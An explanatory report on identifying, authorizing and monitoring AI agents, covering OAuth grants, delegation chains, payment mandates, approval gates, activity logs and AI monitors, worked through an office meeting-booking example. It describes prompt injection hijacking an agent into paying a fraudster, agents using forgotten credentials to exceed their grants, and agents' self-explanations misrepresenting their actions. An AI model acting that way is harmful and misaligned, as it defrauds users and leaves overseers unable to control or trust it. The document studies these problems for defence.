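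Sub-agents are easy to trace while one company runs them all, but the trail is easier to lose when several companies are involved. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent starts sub-agents at several deployers and directs them to make scam calls. The telephone company stores each caller's ID with the record of the call, and investigators follow the links from the sub-agents back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace the calls through IP addresses anyway, and that IDs might only save time. Tracing by ID also requires every deployer to pass the link on. In the meeting example, if the travel company's agent books the flights under the travel company's name alone, the airline can't trace the booking past that company without its help.

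An agent may instead work inside the office manager's own browser, where she is already logged in to the airline. The airline has authenticated her session and has no record of the agent, so by default it attributes every action to her, as Chan and colleagues observe in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. If a planted instruction makes the agent buy the wrong tickets, the airline's log looks the same as if she had bought them herself. Labelling every mouse click as human or automated is probably infeasible, but Chan and colleagues ask whether it would be better to label groups of actions. For example, the agent's browser could sign the final purchase request, so that the airline would see both her account and the software acting in it.

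The last case is an agent that has no deployer apart from its user. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the trained model) and run an agent on a home computer, in which case no company issues an identifier or keeps a log. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service for issuing IDs, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for small websites to obtain the certificates that browsers check. Without something similar, services that require IDs would shut out people who run their own agents or push them towards a large company's product. Otsuka and colleagues similarly worry that verification will sort agents by their owners' resources rather than by risk.

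The signing system already allows something like this, since anyone with a web address can publish a key. But a person can abandon one address and set up another, and Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this. They designed the system for honest visitors who want sites to recognise them. A hotel that wants to be able to sue someone would need a third party, such as a bank or identity service, to vouch that a real person is behind the key.

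### From identification to accountability

OpenAI's white paper makes a case for identifiers that rests on deterrence. Sometimes neither the user nor the deployer will prevent a harm, most obviously when the user is a criminal running a scam. Shavit and colleagues argue that it may still be possible to deter the harm by making it likely that someone will trace it back to the user. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

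1. Some people will use agents to cause harm, or will use them carelessly, and the companies that supply the agents cannot always stop them.
2. If agents carry reliable identifiers, a victim or an investigator can trace a harmful action to a person or organisation.
3. Courts, regulators or business partners can then impose a cost on that person or organisation.
4. People who expect to bear the cost will be more careful, or will not attempt the harm at all.
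5. Reliable identifiers therefore reduce harm.

The claim about deterrence is plausible but rests on analogies. Shavit and colleagues compare identifiers to business registrations, and both of Chan's papers add others, such as car number plates and aircraft tail numbers. None of the three papers tests whether people behave better when someone can trace their agents. Holding someone to account is also harder than identifying them. A fraudster may live abroad, and a registered company may have no assets. Even when everyone is honest, the employee who used the agent, the manager who reviewed its work and the firm that employs them both could each bear part of the responsibility.

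Most of the dispute is about whether identifiers can be reliable enough to trace anyone. Wrongdoers have strong reasons to spoof them, as they already do with identity checks in banking. The 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues distinguishes three attacks. An attacker may alter a genuine ID on its way to the hotel, invent an ID and claim that a reputable company issued it, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures protect against invented IDs. To prevent a genuine ID from being used with a different agent, the deployer has to bind the ID to each thing the agent sends, much as the meeting agent's signature should cover the content of its booking.

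None of these protections works if the private key is stolen. The thief's actions are then traced to the victim, who will find it harder to dispute them the more people trust the system. Chan and colleagues recognise that users could be falsely accused and lack the money or expertise to show that the system failed. They say that an ID should probably not be the sole or conclusive evidence in an investigation. They are right, and this weakens the argument for deterrence only a little, because investigators seldom rely on a single piece of evidence. An owner can also lend an ID to someone else, or use it to buy something for them, as adults do when they buy alcohol for minors.

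Identifying agents could threaten users' privacy even if the technology worked perfectly. A long-running agent leaves traces of its user's habits wherever it presents the same identifier, much as cookies let advertisers follow people across the web. A government could force a deployer to reveal who is behind an agent. Attackers could pick out the agents of wealthy users, learn which sites they visit, and plant malicious instructions there. People who depend on anonymity, such as whistleblowers, might stop using agents for the work where they most need help.

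To limit such surveillance, Shavit and colleagues would keep identification optional outside high-stakes dealings, such as those involving money or private data. Chan and colleagues take a similar position in the 2024 paper. They would focus on large financial transactions and contact with people, and would let agents without IDs keep using services, perhaps with a limit on how many requests they can make. For the meeting, the agent could compare room prices anonymously, but the hotel might ask for an ID before taking a large deposit, and the mail provider might ask for one before sending invitations to strangers. Criminals will decline to identify their agents when they have the choice, so the deterrent depends on whether the services they need require IDs.

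The person responsible for an agent can also be identifiable without being publicly named. A trusted intermediary could hold the office manager's name and release it only for legal action. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it, could let the agent show that a real person is responsible for it without naming her. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues mention a man who took millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts. A platform that knew only how many distinct people were behind its accounts could have caught him sooner. But for a hotel to collect an unpaid bill, someone must be able to recover the name.

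These proofs hide the content of a credential, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that every check still leaves a record of when it happened and who asked for it. Over thousands of checks, these records add up to a detailed picture of what an organisation's agents do. Investigators want to connect events across services and over time, but privacy requires keeping those events unconnected, and Otsuka and colleagues know of no framework that achieves both aims.

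Identifiers are least useful to people who never dealt with the agent. If someone's agent reserves every hotel room in town under false names, a traveller who finds the hotels full has had no chance to ask it for an ID. The hotels did have that chance, and their records could still lead to the culprit. The white paper gives a harder example, in which an agent helps a hacker develop an attack and the victim encounters only the finished attack. There may be no service that saw an identifier. Shavit and colleagues accept that such cases require other approaches to accountability. One they mention is tracing payments, since an agent that pays or collects funds through a bank account leaves the authorities a way to find its owner even if it never identified itself to anyone.

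## Giving an agent limited authority

Authorization is the decision about what an authenticated agent may do, and for whom. It is separate from authentication. For example, a bank may know which agent is requesting a payment and which firm is responsible for that agent, without knowing whether the firm has allowed the payment.

Permission is also different from the technical means to act. *HGC* (Majid, 2026) uses this distinction in a proposal for how organisations can keep control of their agents' work when they switch suppliers. In the meeting example, the payment tool is a capability, because it enables the agent to make payments. The office manager's permission to spend up to 500 euros on a hotel deposit is a grant. Her approval of a 420-euro deposit to one hotel is a decision about a single action. In Majid's design, that approval lapses if the agent changes the amount or the recipient,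 and the agent needs a new decision. Majid has not yet reported an implementation.

### Borrowed passwords

The quickest way to let the agent pay is for the office manager to give it her password for the firm's bank account. People now commonly do this, according to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*. The agent can then do everything she can, including paying strangers and changing the firm's contact details. As with an agent that works inside her browser, the records show only her name. She cannot shut the agent out without changing her own password.

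An agent acting for an office manager is safer with its own credential, which is tied to her account at the bank and works only for certain actions. The bank can then see which agent is making a request and for whom.

A separate credential can still be too powerful. Many services issue API keys, secret strings that a program attaches to its requests. These keys often give broad access for a long time and work for anyone who has a copy. NIST warns that people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that runs on the office manager's computer under her user account has a similar problem because it inherits her files and access rights. NIST suggests confining such an agent to a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can reach only what its task needs.

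Companies can require separate credentials for their own agents, but they have little control over the agents their customers use. NIST expects customers to keep sharing passwords with agents until the secure method is also easy to use.

### A grant for 500 euros

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets a program use part of someone's account at another service without learning the password. It is how a calendar app, for example, gets access to someone's email account. Suppose that the firm's bank supports it for payments. The office manager could authorize the hotel deposit as follows:

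1. The software company's program sends her browser to the bank with a request for permission to pay one named hotel up to 500 euros in total, before Friday evening.
2. She logs in on the bank's own page, so the agent never sees her password. The bank shows her the request, and she consents.
3. The bank sends a one-time code back through her browser. The software company proves its own identity to the bank and exchanges the code for an access token.
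4. When the model proposes to pay the deposit, the scaffold attaches the token to the payment request. The model does not need to see the token.
5. The bank's payment system checks the token and the request, then pays or refuses.

The token either contains the terms of the grant or points to the bank's record of them.

| Term | In the deposit token | What the bank should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The office manager, acting through the software company's agent | A request from a different company's agent |
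| Scope (the permitted actions) | Deposits to the named hotel, up to 500 euros in total | A payment to another account, or a payment of 600 euros |
| Expiry | Friday at 18:00 | A payment on Saturday |
| Intended recipient (the service that should accept the token) | The bank's payment system | A token that the office manager granted for use at the mail provider |

The check in the last row prevents a service that receives a token from using it elsewhere. Without that check, a dishonest hotel could take a token meant for its own booking system and try it at the bank.

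The spending limit is the hardest term to express and enforce. A traditional OAuth scope is a fixed label such as "make payments" and can't specify an amount or a payee. The Rich Authorization Requests extension adds these details. The bank also has to keep a running total. If the limit is *L* and the bank has already paid out *S* under this grant, it should accept a new payment *a* only if *S* + *a* ≤ *L*. If it compared each payment separately with the limit, it would allow two payments of 300 euros that together exceed it. The bank must also process simultaneous requests one after the other, or it could check both against the same outdated total and accept them.

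Many access tokens work for anyone who presents them. To make a stolen token less useful, the bank can tie it to a secret key and require fresh proof with each request that the sender has the key. Otsuka and colleagues describe another option, a token vault, which is a separate program that holds the real credential and gives the agent only a reference to it. A thief who copied the reference could not use it. In September 2026, NIST finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

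### Least privilege

The deposit grant follows the principle of least privilege, under which an agent should have only the permissions its current task requires, and only while the task requires them. The meeting agent can pay one hotel, but it cannot see the firm's balance or pay anyone else.

Least privilege is easier to apply to a program with a fixed routine than to an agent that chooses its own steps. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish it when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. If the named hotel is full, the agent's grant to pay a deposit there is useless. The office manager could have approved any hotel in the city at the start, or the agent could come back to her for a new grant. A broader grant means fewer interruptions, but a mistake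 or an attack can then do more damage.

Permissions that are harmless on their own may be risky in combination. The meeting agent might need the directors' calendars and flight details, which together could reveal that the firm is negotiating a merger. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user has a right to see the result.

Some connections that agents rely on are too coarse to enforce least privilege. Otsuka and colleagues object that an agent that authenticates to a Model Context Protocol server implicitly gains access to every tool on it. If a hotel's server offers tools for checking prices, making bookings and cancelling them, an agent that needs only prices gets all three. They also find that a tool call has no verifiable link to the consent that justified it.

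### Authority that passes down a chain

When the meeting agent starts a sub-agent to book flights, it passes on some of its authority. The sequence of grants from the office manager to the agent to the sub-agent is a delegation chain. Each step may narrow the authority but must never widen it. If *P*₀ is the set of actions open to the office manager, *P*₁ the set she grants to the agent, and *P*₂ the set the agent grants to its sub-agent, this rule is *P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁ ⊆ *P*₀. For instance, she might control the whole travel budget and let the agent spend 500 euros on a deposit and 2,000 on flights. The agent would then give the sub-agent authority only to buy flights.

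This rule is not enough to limit spending. If the agent gives two sub-agents a limit of 2,000 euros each, neither has more authority than the agent, but together they can spend 4,000. The agent has to split the budget between them, or a service has to count all their purchases against one shared limit.

The airline must also be able to check the chain, because a sub-agent's own description of its authority is not proof. One partial solution is an "on-behalf-of" token, which records the user and the agent in separate fields. This shows the airline that a flight-booking agent is acting for the office manager. If the agent used her password instead, the airline would see only her. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes extending this approach to longer chains. It builds on OpenID Connect, a standard that adds information about the user's identity to OAuth. The proposal requires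 systems to validate every step of the chain, reject any step that widens authority, and obtain explicit consent from whoever delegates. It also recommends time limits and lets organisations cap the length of a chain.

South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build on the same two standards so that existing internet services would have less to change. They propose tokens through which a user delegates authority to an agent. They also suggest that the user could set a policy in one place that would automatically apply to all of her agents. The office manager could then lower her spending limits once for all of them. However, a central policy can bind only the agents and services connected to it.

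### When the next agent belongs to another company

The meeting agent might ask a travel company's agent to book the flights, with a limit of 2,000 euros and economy class only. The airline would then need evidence that the office manager authorized the meeting agent, that the meeting agent passed this authority to the travel company's agent, and that the ticket falls within that authority.

Otsuka and colleagues explain why the airline can't currently get this evidence. It has no prior reason to trust whoever issued the first token. No widely deployed token type records the whole chain in a form others can verify. Companies also lack a shared vocabulary for permissions, so even with a complete record, a program could not reliably tell whether one company's "corporate fare booking" is narrower than another's "economy flights". South (2025) also places delegated authority among the complex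 long-term questions that highly autonomous agents raise, in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation.

In practice, the travel company would probably buy the tickets through its own account with the airline, which lets it book any fare for any customer. The office manager's limit would then be only a sentence in a message between two agents. If the travel company's agent misread it and bought business-class seats, the airline would have no reason to refuse. The firm could still protect itself by letting the travel company collect no more than 2,000 euros from it. The travel company would then bear any extra cost from a misunderstanding further down the chain, at least at first.

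### NIST's work on existing standards

In a concept paper that NIST published on 5 February 2026, Booth and colleagues ask for advice on a possible demonstration project. Their questions include whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to tie its actions back to a human's authorization, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection.

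The paper proposes adapting standards that organisations already use. OAuth would handle authorization, and OpenID Connect would carry information about users and their consent. The SPIFFE framework would give cryptographic identities to running software. Organisations could use SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across several systems, to create, update and revoke agents' identities. Next Generation Access Control would support detailed rules based on the attributes of the user and of the resource the agent is trying to use.

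NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of a conference talk that November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). One respondent, the identity company SpruceID, wanted the demonstration to compare OAuth with systems in which the agent carries a credential that defines the agent's permissions. NIST concluded in an August blog post that drew on the responses that many organisations were repeating old mistakes, especially sharing credentials and granting overly broad access. The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. The demonstration project was still being planned in November.

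NIST treats existing standards as the foundation for future agent protocols. Otsuka and colleagues argue instead that identity systems for agents need to be designed from first principles, because existing systems assume a single step of delegation and a human who consents at a particular moment. NIST's position is convincing for the hotel deposit, which fits OAuth well once the bank can express a spending limit and count spending against it. The flights support Otsuka and colleagues' position. NIST's first project would not settle the disagreement, because it covers only agents inside organisations and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. The airline would be dealing with such external agents when the travel company's customers use agents to book flights.

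### Signed payment mandates

Payments are a good place to test delegation between companies because banks and merchants already share rules for moving money and resolving disputes. In September 2025, Google and more than 60 other organisations announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses a signed digital record, called a mandate, to show what a user has allowed.

If the office manager is present when the agent is ready to pay, the hotel signs an offer that states the rooms, dates and price, and she signs it too. Her signature covers only that purchase and records what Majid calls a decision. If she will be away, she can sign an "intent mandate" in advance, which records what Majid calls a grant. It might allow a deposit of up to 500 euros for five rooms on certain dates, and expire on Friday. The agent can then accept a suitable offer without her.

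The mandate accompanies the transaction, so the hotel and the payment companies can check her permission without access to the firm's internal systems. It is also useful evidence in a dispute. If the hotel charges 600 euros, the firm can show that she authorized no more than 500.

A mandate cannot show that the agent chose well. An intent mandate that allows any hotel in the city also allows a bad one, or a fraudulent one that the payment companies have not yet detected. The protection also depends on who can sign, because an agent that can use the office manager's signing key without her involvement can sign its own mandates.

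### When an authorized agent is hijacked

The main objection to relying on authorization is that an attacker may not need to steal or forge anything. A language model receives its user's instructions and the text of web pages in the same stream, and it may follow instructions on a page as if they came from the user. Suppose that planted text on a travel website leads the meeting agent to send its deposit to a fraudulent hotel. The fraudster gets the money because the payment passes every check: the agent's signature is genuine, its intent mandate is valid, and the price is below 500 euros.

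Security engineers call a hijacked agent of this kind a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone else induces to misuse it. Protecting the token better does not help, because the agent can still use the token directly or ask the vault to use it. A signed record could even make matters worse for the victim, because it makes the fraudulent payment look like one she approved.

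Anthropic reported in February 2026 how often such attacks worked against Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model. None succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, about 18% of single attempts succeeded without additional safeguards. Attackers given 200 attempts succeeded about 79% of the time without the safeguards and 57% with them. If each attempt had an independent 18% chance, success within 200 attempts would be almost certain, so some of the test situations must have been much harder to attack than others. Anthropic has released stronger models since, and these exact rates no longer describe its current products, but they show how much the result depends on the agent's surroundings and the attacker's persistence. Someone who plants text on a popular website gets a new attempt with each agent that reads it.

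Authorization cannot establish whether an action reflects the user's wishes. Limits are still useful, because a limit enforced by the bank applies even when an attacker controls the agent. A sensible test for any grant of authority is therefore how much the firm would lose if an attacker used all of it.

### Limits that still help, and what they cost

A spending cap is the simplest such limit. With a cap of 500 euros, an attacker who hijacks the meeting agent can steal at most 500 euros through that grant. A firm with 200 agents, each with this cap, could still lose 100,000 euros to an attack that worked on all of them, so it may want to cap their combined spending too. Caps don't prevent harm that involves no spending, such as sending the directors' travel plans to a stranger. They also sometimes block legitimate work. If the only suitable hotel requires a deposit of 550 euros, the agent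 has to stop, and the rooms may be gone by the time the office manager raises the limit.

Naming the recipient protects more than a cap alone. If the bank will pay only the hotel the office manager chose, planted text cannot redirect the money to another account. But she then has to choose the hotel herself, which was part of the job she wanted to delegate.

The firm can also separate reading untrusted text from taking powerful actions. One sub-agent could read hotel websites without access to email, private files or payments. It would return only a form with fixed fields for the hotel's name, price and availability. A second agent could pay the deposit but would never see the original pages, so instructions hidden in them would not reach it. The first agent could still be tricked into entering a false price or recommending a bad hotel, so the second agent should check the form against a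 trusted source, such as the bank's record of the hotel's account.

This separation makes the agent less flexible. A hotel's website might explain that groups can get a discount by writing to a particular address, but a form with three fields has no place for that. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) tested a more sophisticated separation, in which untrusted text could not change the sequence of actions set by the user's request. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That loss seems small enough to accept for an agent that handles money, though it could be greater in open-ended work, where the agent has to work out its next step from what it reads.

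All these limits work only if the agent has no other way to act. Majid states that an organisation can enforce its rules only on actions that pass through its checks. If the office manager once emailed the company's credit card number to a colleague, and the meeting agent can search her mailbox, a hijacked agent may be able to pay with the card and ignore the 500-euro grant. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. Before relying on a spending limit, the firm would therefore need to find and remove any passwords, keys and card numbers that its agent can read.

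## Human approval, activity logs and automatic monitoring

A 500-euro limit caps what the firm can lose on the hotel deposit, but it doesn't help anyone notice that the agent has booked the wrong week. People have three main ways to learn that an agent needs correcting. An approval gate makes the agent wait for a person's consent before it acts. An activity log lets someone check afterwards what the agent did. An automatic monitor, usually a second AI system, checks the agent's actions as they happen and can block them or alert a person.

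For choosing between approval and a log, Shavit and colleagues suggest that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. Put more generally, the harder an action is to undo, the earlier someone should check it. The possible damage matters too. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that sorts actions by both reversibility and impact. Software blocks the dangerous ones outright, lets the low-risk ones through, and sends only the remainder to a person. For the meeting agent, the result might look like this:

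| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Damage if it is wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare hotel prices | Nothing to undo | Almost none | Log |
| Reserve rooms with free cancellation until Wednesday | Yes, until Wednesday | Small | Log, which someone reads by Tuesday |
| Email the five invitations | No, but a correction is possible | Confusion, some embarrassment | One approval for the text and the recipients |
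| Pay a non-refundable deposit | No | Up to 500 euros | Approval of the hotel, dates and amount |
| Buy the flights | Often only for a fee | Up to 2,000 euros | Approval of the itinerary and price |
| Send the directors' calendars outside the firm | No | Possibly very large | Blocked |

An automatic monitor could check every row of the log. Some actions, like the reservation, can be reversed only for a limited time. From Thursday the firm can no longer cancel for free, so a log that nobody opens before then does not protect the firm.

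Only a small share of an agent's actions may need a person's attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, Anthropic's own model classified the calls from limited context, and almost half of them came from software engineering, where people can test and discard work before releasing it. The share of irreversible actions would probably be higher for an agent that mainly handles emails and payments.

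### How often people let agents run unchecked

The same study looked at how people supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned approvals off entirely in about 20% of their sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The data cover late 2025 and early 2026.

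Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that these users would catch a dangerous action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also take on harder projects, which need more guidance.

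Other research suggests that many people are tired of being asked. In the interviews and survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and giving up on review because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information, so repeated approval may not mean growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both.

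By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show whether users were reviewing the requests carefully, because if 97% of the requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them. IMDA's suggestion of measuring how often people overrule an agent has the same problem, since a low rate could mean a good agent or a careless reviewer. Telling these apart requires inserting a request that is known to be bad and checking whether the reviewer rejects it.

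### What reviewers catch

In a test that Anthropic paid for, a research vendor gave 1,053 professional testers a coding task in an artificial environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

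The company tested its own product and published the results while announcing that automatic review would become the default. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on a live system. Even so, the true figure would have to be much higher than 13.6% for the safeguard to be dependable.

A reviewer can see a dangerous command in the approval prompt. Hossain's group studied a harder problem, in which the request looks fine but the agent's earlier steps make it unsafe. For example, the office manager might tell the meeting agent not to share the directors' calendars, and the agent might later ask to send "schedule.pdf" to the hotel. The hotel is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can see the problem only by learning that the agent copied the calendars into the file.

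In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
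| The exact action, with its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers clearly made better decisions when they had more information, but the benefit of arranging it well is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last interface reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, both interfaces did equally badly, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 each. On average, half the requests these reviewers saw were unsafe, which may have kept them alert. In an office, where nearly every request is harmless, people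 would have more reason to stop checking.

Users can write standing rules in advance instead of approving each action, but in one study this stopped less agent overreach. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared the two approaches with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven actions. The share was about 20 percentage points lower among people who first set "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

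Few of the unrequested actions in this group went ahead because of the rules themselves. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then usually approved. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. It is unclear why this group approved actions more readily than the others, and assignment was not fully random because Yan recruited some of the group later. Some participants may also have wanted the actions they approved. When asked about every action, 88% of participants let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many people might welcome.

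### The time left for each decision

If one employee has *T* minutes a day to review requests from *N* agents, and each agent asks for approval *r* times a day, the average time per decision is *T* / (*N* × *r*) minutes. With 20 agents, 30 requests per agent and an eight-hour day, that is 480 / 600 = 0.8 minutes, or 48 seconds.

This is slightly more than the 38.6-second median for reviewers who had the full log, but half of their decisions took longer, and the example assumes the employee takes no breaks and has no other duties. Those reviewers also approved about a third of the unsafe requests. If 1% of the 600 requests are unsafe and the employee approves the same share of them, that is about two unsafe approvals a day. With 40 agents, the employee has only 24 seconds per request. People spent roughly that long when they saw only the exact action, and they approved 43% of the unsafe requests.

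Hiring a second reviewer would restore the 48 seconds, but requesting approval less often would give the employee far more time. If each of the 20 agents needs approval only three times a day, for payments and other irreversible steps, the employee has eight minutes per decision, which is long enough to open the hotel's website and check the dates.

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require human approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in less friction, but the experiments support its argument. They don't support dropping approval for the few actions that matter most. For those actions, Hossain's results favour a prompt that quotes the office manager's original instruction, gives the exact payment, and states what the payment would do. The approval should also lapse if the amount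 or recipient changes, as in Majid's design.

People may also be more useful when they review a plan rather than individual requests. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of that difference surely reflects taste, since a plan offers more to disagree with than a routine command. Still, the office manager could approve the hotel, dates and budget together at the start, and then review only the payments.

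Shavit and colleagues note that having a human in the loop can help to assign liability as well as prevent mistakes. Holding the approver liable is reasonable if they had the time and information to decide, but unfair if they were an employee approving the four-hundredth request of the day. A firm could also be tempted to keep approval gates mainly so that it has someone to blame.

### What a log has to record

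A log slows the agent much less than an approval gate, so it can cover every action. Many logs are written to help engineers fix faults, however, and are of little use in a dispute. If the hotel says that the agent booked five rooms and the firm says that it asked for four, an investigator needs a record that connects the instruction to the result. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call this connection "decision–action lineage". It runs from the source data through the decision and the action to its effects, with an entry for each handoff between agents. For the deposit, a usable log would include:

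- the office manager's instruction in her own words, and the limits in force at the time
- the identifier of the running copy of the agent, and which credential it used
- the web pages, messages and files that the agent had read before it proposed the payment
- the exact request, including the recipient, amount and time, as the scaffold sent it
- who approved the payment, what the prompt showed them, and any decision by an automatic monitor
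- the bank's reply, and whether the money actually moved
- any task passed to another agent, with the authority that went with it

It is easy to leave what the agent read out of the log, but without it an investigator may be unable to tell a hijacking from an ordinary mistake. A record of what the approval prompt showed is just as important to the office manager, since it may be her only proof that she agreed to something other than what the agent did.

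Current models often write out their reasoning before they act, and an agent can also explain its actions afterwards. This text is useful for spotting a misunderstanding or a sudden change of goal, but it is poor evidence on its own. Shavit and colleagues cite early research in which models did not always rely on the reasoning they had written. Explanations requested afterwards are less reliable still, because the agent is likely to make up a plausible one. An attacker who has hijacked the agent may also have influenced its explanation. The log should therefore come from software outside the agent's control that records the requests the agent actually sends. Hossain and colleagues built their reviewing system this way and never used the agent's description of its own actions.

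The firm can also compare the log with records that the software company did not write, such as the bank statement and the hotel's confirmation. If the log shows one deposit and the statement shows two, something is wrong with the agent, the log or the bank. This ordinary accounting check is one of the few that work across companies without a new standard. It helps less with the flights if the travel company buys them through its own account, because the firm would see one payment to the travel company and nothing about how its agent chose the tickets.

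### A second AI system as monitor

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's monitorability as how well others can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In the meeting example, the scaffold could send each proposed action and the office manager's request to a monitor before running the action. The monitor would let the action proceed, block it, or pass it to the office manager.

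In rough outline, Claude Code's automatic mode uses a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to check each proposed action and block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval.

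Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In another test, outside evaluators made 720 attempts to hijack agents with planted instructions, and none succeeded in automatic mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without it, so the result is mostly due to the models' own resistance and is weak evidence that the monitor works.

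Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automatic review is better than constant prompts, but notes that the monitor still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the hijacking results, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

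A monitor does not have to be a language model. Hossain and colleagues tested one that tracks which data went into each file and compares a proposed action with the user's restrictions. With one agent, it cut harmful runs from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. When the monitor had only partial records, it detected 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%. It also blocked whatever it could not assess, so agents completed only 77% of legitimate tasks. The software company's monitor would always have only partial records for the flights, because it has no record of what happens inside the travel company's agent.

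A monitor can refer doubtful cases to a person, but the person may still approve actions it was right to flag. In one of Yan's groups, a model reviewed the 18 actions and referred ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. The participants approved 46% of those seven. A referral should at least explain what the monitor found suspicious.

### Cost, privacy and shared failures

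Using the same model to run an agent and check everything it writes could double the computing bill, and the bill could rise further if the monitor reasons at length about each step. A smaller model is cheaper but may miss misbehaviour by a more capable agent. Shavit and colleagues worry that companies competing on price will cut back on monitoring. They also note that recognising a mistake may be easier than doing the task correctly, so a small monitor could be good enough. Anthropic's check uses a few extra tokens (the units of text that models process) for each action, and in August the company stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for them. Hossain's monitor made no extra calls to a language model and added a median of 24 milliseconds per check.

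Privacy is a harder problem. To judge whether the agent should send a file to the hotel, the monitor may need to read the file, the firm's emails and the directors' calendars. If the software company keeps this material, a thief could steal it or a court could order the company to hand it over. People who know that someone may review their sessions might also censor themselves, and a government could use the same monitoring to control what people do with AI. The firm could reduce these risks by running the monitor on its own machines and keeping the full content only for actions that the monitor blocks, but later investigators would then have less evidence.

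A monitor may also fail at the same moment as the agent. If both read a web page with planted instructions, the page could hijack both, and nobody would receive an alert. If the agent and monitor are copies of one model, they may also share a misunderstanding. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 actions and its monitor catches 89% of mistakes. Then 11 get through. If half of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that the monitor shares, it misses those 50 and 5 or 6 of the others, so roughly 55 get through. A test that contained only the other kind of mistake would still show a catch rate of 89%.

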